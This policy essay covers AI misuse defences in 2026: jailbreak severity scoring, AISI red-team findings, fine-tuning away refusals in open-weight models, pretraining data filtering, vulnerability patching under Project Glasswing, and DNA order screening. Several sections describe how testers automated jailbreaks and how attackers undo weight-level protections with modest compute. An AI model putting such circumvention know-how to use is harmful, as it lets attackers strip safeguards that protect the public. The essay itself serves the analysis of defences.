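Anthropic thinks safeguards probably can't make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and it distinguishes three degrees of failure. A minor jailbreak gets answers only to requests in the safety margin, which were probably harmless anyway. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a particular dangerous behaviour. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours.

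After the dispute over Amazon's findings, Anthropic proposed a common scale and began developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into an attack.
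- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

The sum of the scores gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the result if the formula misses something, such as a flaw that will take a long time to fix, but they can't lower it.

Capability gain counts most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it gets level 0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to Log4Shell before anyone else could find it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, since every scanner can detect the flaw.

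Publishing a working jailbreak also raises its severity on this scale, even though the technique itself has not changed. A technique can score zero for discoverability while a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, but it gets the maximum once it is public.

Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low, because weaker models could do the same work. The company clearly benefits from a scale that supports its side of the argument. Comparing a jailbreak with other available tools still makes sense, because blocking one model does little if an attacker can get the same help from another. But one developer's weak safeguards then lower the score of every other developer's failures. As open-weight models improve, a jailbreak that would be serious today may count as minor next year, even though the attacks it enables are just as harmful.

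Anthropic reported that its new classifier blocks the Amazon technique over 99% of the time. That rate applies only to a technique the company had studied for about two weeks, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier would block a new one.

### What outside testers have found

By the time AISI published its trends report, it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems gave answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. But some models had become much harder to jailbreak. AISI compared two systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique, while breaking the second took more than seven hours and a new technique.

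That improvement did not extend to every model or subject. AISI found that simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and that safeguards were often weaker outside biology. It also found almost no connection between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. How strong the safeguards were depended mostly on how much work the developer had put into them.

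Attackers can automate some of the search for jailbreaks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how AISI staff used a program to send one model thousands of prompts until it gave instructions for making a lethal mixture. They also got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. In February 2026, AISI had introduced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

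These tests probably make the whole service look easier to break than it is. When AISI tested OpenAI's biology safeguards, the company provided unreleased prototypes, models with some protections removed, and its internal rules on biological misuse. It also switched off some enforcement during testing. A criminal has none of this help, and a company that monitors user accounts should notice thousands of failed prompts. But AISI has a small team, and a popular model may have many attackers who share what they learn.

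Fable 5 did better in the tests that Anthropic reported at its launch. Outside researchers found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of paid searching, according to ITPro, and neither did specialist testing companies. As of 30 June, Anthropic knew of none. Together with CAISI's favourable view of the safeguards, which Anthropic also reported, this is good evidence that Fable was harder to break than the systems in AISI's report. It is weaker evidence that it will stay that way, since attackers can keep looking for as long as the model is on sale.

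### Once someone has the weights

All these layers except the model's trained refusals run on the company's servers, so they don't protect a copy of the model once someone has downloaded or stolen the weights. Anyone with the weights can also remove the refusals cheaply by fine-tuning.

A developer that wants to protect an open-weight model has to build the protection into the weights. Most attempts have used further training on a finished model, either to make it refuse dangerous questions or to remove its knowledge of a subject. These methods usually leave much of the knowledge in place, so a little retraining makes it accessible again. Attackers have consistently undone these protections within several hundred training steps, and often in far fewer.

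O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep potentially dangerous knowledge of biology out of a model by using a two-stage filter to remove documents about it before training. The first stage searched for suspicious terms, which another AI model had extracted from about 24,000 technical documents. More than 90% of the training documents passed this stage without further checks. In the second stage, a classifier decided which of the rest to remove. The whole filter used less than 1% as much computing as training.

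The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, some on filtered text and one on the unfiltered text. A stricter version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every document with enough suspicious terms, about 8% of the total. The models trained on filtered text had much less knowledge of the dangerous subjects, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

To test how durable the filtering was, the team retrained the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens on text about biological threats. The models still substantially resisted the retraining, and withstood more than ten times as much of it as models protected by earlier methods.

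But even that attack needed little computing power. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so one H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed could process the 300 million tokens in about nine hours. Collecting the text might take an attacker longer. The experiment shows that filtering is much better than the alternatives, but it doesn't show that filtering would stop a group with a few chips and several months.

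### The model can still read

Filtering is also weaker once research is published, because a user can give the model a paper that was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt or a search tool supplied it.

One example question from the test of biological knowledge concerns mutations that let H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals, the subject of the two papers that journals delayed and then published in 2012. A developer can leave such papers out of the training data, but anyone can download them and ask the model to explain them.

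The team had some success against this with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material. It worked best when combined with filtering, since each made up for a weakness in the other. However, every defence they tested failed when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the dangerous text.

### Making lost knowledge harder to restore

Researchers have since tried to make retraining harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed medical documents from the training data, as in *Deep Ignorance*, but after every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents in one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text.

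The researchers measured how much medical text an attacker would need to make the model predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model does. In a model with about a billion weights, the attacker needed 0.10 million tokens against filtering alone and 2.09 million against the researchers' method, about 20 times as many. In a model about a ninth of that size, the advantage was only threefold. If the advantage keeps growing with size, the method could be very useful for large models, but the biggest open models have hundreds of times more weights than any model tested.

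The attack still takes very little compute at this scale. By the same calculation as before, one H100 could process 2.09 million tokens in about half a minute. Filtering alone also failed much sooner here than in *Deep Ignorance*, but the tests are hard to compare because medicine overlaps with much ordinary text, and learning to predict medical papers differs from learning to answer questions about biological threats.

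Suppressing a model's knowledge of one subject can also weaken its knowledge of related ones. Glarou and Jaggi's largest model became somewhat worse at biology, though less so than at medicine. A company selling to drug developers might not accept that loss. To avoid this problem, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests giving the public a filtered model and vetted users a complete one. This would combine filtering with trusted access, but the developer would have to keep the complete model's weights secret.

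Some developers of specialised biological models already filter their training data. The data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded viruses that infect people, animals or plants, and the data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. An attacker could retrain such a model on virus sequences from public databases, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody had tested how well the filtering resists retraining. It reports experiments that measure what it takes to restore the missing ability in protein models of several sizes, trained on differently filtered data.

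Filtering is less promising against hacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Finding flaws in software takes general skill at reading and writing programs, which a developer can't remove without ruining the model for ordinary programmers.

A developer also has to choose to filter the training data before training begins. Companies that publish weights to win customers have little reason to release a model that knows less than a competitor's. Filtering also comes too late for GLM-5.3 and other models that people have already downloaded.

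## What protects society once a capability has spread?

Nobody can delete GLM-5.3 from a criminal's computer, but a hospital can make its computer systems harder to break into and quicker to recover. Bernardi and colleagues call this adaptation, meaning reducing the harm an AI capability does without changing who has it.

### One attack, from use to impact

Bernardi and colleagues trace harm through five steps. A developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Containment and model safeguards act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the other three, through avoidance, defence and remedy.

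Suppose a gang uses a downloaded model to find a flaw in a hospital's booking software, and plans to lock the patient records and demand a ransom. Avoidance means making the gang less likely to try this, or denying it something it needs. The hospital can take the software's administration page off the public internet, and governments can agree to prosecute such gangs across borders. Punishment counts as avoidance even though it follows the crime, because its main purpose is to discourage the next gang.

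Defence means preparing for the gang to attack anyway. The hospital can install a patch for the flaw, require a second proof of identity at login, and share warnings with other hospitals.

Remedy limits the harm if the gang gets in. With offline backups, the hospital can restore its records without paying. Backup power and paper forms keep the wards running in the meantime, and staff who have practised rebuilding the system will restore it sooner.

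Several mediocre measures can add up to good protection. In an invented example, gangs attack 100 hospitals a year, costing each $10 million, or $1 billion in all. If avoidance prevents 40 attacks, defence stops two-thirds of the other 60, and remedy halves the cost of each successful attack, the total falls to $100 million. Bernardi and colleagues offer their framework as a way to think of such measures and do not estimate how well any of them works. They also warn that societies can be slow to adapt, as when they took decades to act on the known harms of smoking.

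### The adaptation buffer

Defenders of hospitals and power grids have less time than that. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time they have, which runs from a capability's first appearance in a frontier model until attackers can easily get a model that has it.

Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer, the time defenders have to prepare before a dangerous capability spreads. One is to delay the spread with limited restrictions, such as keeping new frontier models private for a while. The other is to predict the capability before it arrives, so that defenders can start earlier. Developers already test how much their models help people make biological weapons. In early 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner considered this forecast clear enough for defenders to begin preparing.

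She admits that the buffer may be too short. Several threats could arrive at once, or operators of critical infrastructure could be very hard to reform. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking. GLM-5.3 came close to this, if Z.ai's account of building it on an existing base model is right.

### What defenders did with the buffer of 2026

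The buffer for building exploits without human help lasted about five months, from Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3. Project Glasswing was the main attempt to use that time. Anthropic began with about 50 partners and announced about 150 more on 2 June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

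Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed its flaws fastest. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that the Firefox 150 release fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview. An attacker could have triggered 180 of them through a user's normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Most of the rest required unusual steps from the victim. In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code.

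An attacker would usually have to combine any one of those 180 flaws with others to take over the computer, because Firefox runs each website in a restricted process. Mozilla had also closed one route out of that process earlier by changing the browser's design instead of fixing bugs one at a time. According to Mozilla's logs, the AI models tried this route many times and failed. A design change like this can stop attacks through flaws that nobody has found yet.

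Mozilla argues that defenders will eventually gain the advantage as software flaws become easier to find. Attackers could once spend months finding a single flaw that everyone else had missed. If models make every flaw easy to find, defenders can find and fix them too, and Mozilla believes a program has only a finite number. This is plausible for Firefox, which has paid engineers and tests its own code constantly. Mozilla warns that the argument may not hold for programs that grow too complex for people to understand as AI writes more of the code.

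Open-source projects have had more trouble keeping up, because many depend on volunteers. Anthropic scans widely used projects with its models, reports the flaws to their maintainers, and posts the totals on a public dashboard. By 22 May, it had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97 (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws (Anthropic, 2026).

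The share of flaws that were patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported no new ones.

The real situation is probably somewhat better. Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers make without announcing them. It also sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. Many of the flaws are minor, and maintainers seem to fix the worst ones first. As of May, they had patched 14% of the serious flaws, compared with 6% of all flaws.

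People are the bottleneck at every stage after discovery. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%, but only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws had reached maintainers. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report more slowly to give them time to write patches. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* says maintainers have never been under more stress, partly because they also receive so many AI-generated reports from other people.

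Companies that fix their own code can move much faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used its Opus 4.7 model to patch more than 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day. Anthropic gave this figure while promoting a product, but these customers were plausibly faster because they did not have to report each flaw to someone else and wait for a fix.

Outsiders have found Anthropic's figures hard to check. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that the company was asking people to trust it. Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, which lets people confirm later that it has not changed the details but does not help them judge how serious an unpublished flaw is. VulnCheck, a security company, examined the findings Anthropic had revealed and found 18 that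 maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Other people were therefore finding some of the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending.

### From a patch to a protected user

Anthropic reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That figure was probably too low, because most of the flaws were still unpatched in May and the average could not yet include the slowest cases.

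Users then have to install the patch. In its 2026 report on data breaches, the telecommunications company Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations. CyberScoop reports that the median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. The organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the entries on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to use, down from 38%. CPO Magazine notes that the data end in October 2025, so they do not reflect the extra patches of 2026.

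Writing a patch takes two weeks and installing it takes a median of 43 days, about two months in total and well within the buffer. But many organisations take longer than the median, and some never finish.

Users who are slow to install a patch are in more danger once the details of the flaw are public. Software companies usually publish a flaw 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after the patch, whichever comes first. The 45-day period is barely longer than the median installation time, so nearly half of the installations could still be unfinished when attackers can read how the flaw works. Mozilla normally keeps detailed reports of Firefox flaws private for several months after a fix. Waiting longer protects slow users of one program, but it also keeps other programmers from learning to look for the same mistake.

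Some protections do not depend on patching a particular flaw. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed logs that help staff notice an intruder. These are old recommendations, and an organisation can follow them before anyone finds the flaw an attacker would use.

### Screening DNA orders

Someone who gets instructions for a virus or toxin from an AI model still needs DNA. A supplier that screens its orders compares the requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, considers who the customer is, and then fills, delays or refuses the order. Screening is a form of avoidance in Bernardi's framework, and it works the same way whichever model the customer used.

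On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national DNA screening policy. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with a system that NIST has verified. They must also verify their customers, keep records for eight years and report flagged orders. Recipients that break the rules can lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

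The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA inside a laboratory. Apart from limited offline use, these machines must block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised.

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from a supplier that does no screening. NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills into a law covering every supplier, but neither had passed by 12 November. A later president could also revise the policy, and NIST's part of the work depends on funding.

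Other countries leave gaps as well. Britain has published guidance and is considering a law, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, and a customer refused in one country can try another. But Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep their American customers, even without a treaty.

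Technology is also making screening harder. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit with a DNA security programme, write that scientists can now assemble genomes from such short pieces of DNA that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own. They add that many current screening procedures may not withstand AI agents. Laboratories can also make short pieces on benchtop machines, and as far as the team can tell, nobody works full time on securing them.

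Monrad and colleagues propose that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screen and each of those catches 90% of dangerous orders, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier has a 72% chance of being blocked. A terrorist who tries five random suppliers would then have an 81% chance of getting the DNA from at least one, since the chance that all five orders are blocked is 0.72⁵, or 19%.

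However, the chance that at least one supplier flags him is 1 − 0.28⁵, or 99.8%. Reporting flagged orders to the police is therefore far more useful than refusal alone, provided that someone investigates in time. The calculation assumes that the terrorist does not know which suppliers skip screening. If he knows, he can order from one of them and nobody will report him. Monrad and colleagues therefore want policies and disclosures to keep it uncertain which suppliers screen.

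### Which defences fit the buffer?

Vaccines and disease detection help only after someone has released a pathogen. The first known COVID-19 patients fell ill in December 2019, and scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December, nearly 11 months later. Vaccinating most adults took many more months, even in rich countries.

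Governments can't make such a vaccine during the buffer, because they don't know which pathogen an attacker will choose. But they can prepare to respond faster. Toner suggests building vaccine capacity that can expand quickly, funding broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease monitoring. Protective equipment is especially useful early in an outbreak, because people can use it before anyone has designed a vaccine.

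The table compares defences with a buffer of four to seven months, which is AISI's estimate for cyber tasks. The buffer in biology may differ, so the biological rows show only what would happen if it were equally short.

| Defence | Time it takes | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| A well-staffed company fixes its own program | Weeks to a few months | Yes |
| An organisation installs a new patch | About two months, including writing the patch | Yes, at the median |
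| Maintainers fix the open-source flaws reported by November | Almost four years at the 2026 pace | No |
| US screening policy takes full effect | 11 months from publication, in October 2027 | No |
| Most DNA suppliers screen orders and customers | 2030, if Sentinel Bio's goal is met | No |
| Scientists identify a new disease | About a month for COVID-19 | The work starts after an attack |
| Scientists develop a vaccine | Nearly 11 months for COVID-19 | No, and the work starts after an attack |

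A single organisation can carry out most of the defences that fit within the buffer before a capability spreads, using its own staff. Defences that need legislation, volunteers or agreement among many suppliers take longer, as does replacing old cryptographic hardware. Starting these early would help more than even a restriction that doubled the buffer. Toner thought the biological buffer had already begun in 2025. The White House published its screening policy more than a year and a half after OpenAI's warning, and the policy will need almost another year to take full effect.

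### Does restriction help or hinder adaptation?

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to put most of their effort into resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They consider nonproliferation brittle because it relies on one barrier. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could break that barrier, and the damage would be worse if nobody had prepared. Better defenses at hospitals and DNA suppliers would still help, whichever model an attacker used.

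They give three signs that a government intervention is extraordinary and needs a stronger justification: it acts on harms that are expected but not yet seen, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for those harms, or it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The June directive against Fable 5 shows the first two signs and partly shows the third, since officials used an existing export law to achieve something Congress had never clearly authorised.

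Compulsory DNA screening also fits the first two of Kapoor and Narayanan's three signs, because it burdens honest suppliers to prevent an attack that has not happened. Yet they support better screening. The signs are therefore a poor guide to which restrictions are worthwhile unless one also considers cost, and screening costs far less than withdrawing a general-purpose model. Kapoor and Narayanan also fear that each restriction will lead to a stricter one. That has not clearly happened in the United States, where the government lifted the Fable controls within weeks and repealed its unused rule on model weights.

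Their best historical example is the fuzzer, a program that feeds another program huge numbers of unexpected inputs to see what breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download them, and they became standard tools for defenders. But a fuzzer mostly finds crashes, and a skilled person then has to turn a crash into an attack. GLM-5.3 can reportedly also write the attack, so attackers without those skills gain more from it than they did from fuzzers.

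Kapoor and Narayanan were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who, by their summary, thinks AI justifies extraordinary measures because its dangerous abilities can surprise even the developers. Such surprises are a serious problem for adaptation, since defenders cannot prepare early for something nobody predicted. They also make a temporary restriction more useful, because it gives defenders time to catch up.

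Biology provides the strongest argument for restriction. ChinaTalk points out that a biosecurity system can work 99.9% of the time and still fail catastrophically if one competent attacker finds the gap. A pandemic can't be undone the way a hospital can restore its records from a backup. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can act on each of these. This does give defenders more chances to stop an attack, but most of those defences are not in place yet.

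Defenders are also slow and short of money, as the unpatched open-source flaws show. Kapoor and Narayanan concede much of this. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and they admit the US government is bad at work that requires many agencies to cooperate. The new screening policy came out 15 months after the deadline in President Trump's executive order. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments find restrictions tempting partly because a president can impose them alone.

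Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. Toner includes limited restrictions in her plan, and Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages so that society has time to adapt. But all of them doubt that restriction can work as the main defence for long.

Restriction and adaptation depend on each other because the number of flaws defenders fix is their daily rate multiplied by the number of days they have. At the 2026 rate of about three a day, one more month of restricted access would let open-source maintainers fix about 100 more flaws. If funding doubled their rate, they would fix about 200 in that month. Over a five-month buffer, doubling the rate would fix as many extra flaws as five more months of restriction, and maintainers could keep up the higher rate after attackers had the model. Anthropic has begun to support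 a programme that helps maintainers handle reports.

Restrictions can also weaken defense by shutting out defenders, as the June directive did to the Glasswing partners. Anthropic's own restriction had already left thousands of hospitals and volunteer maintainers with only weaker models.
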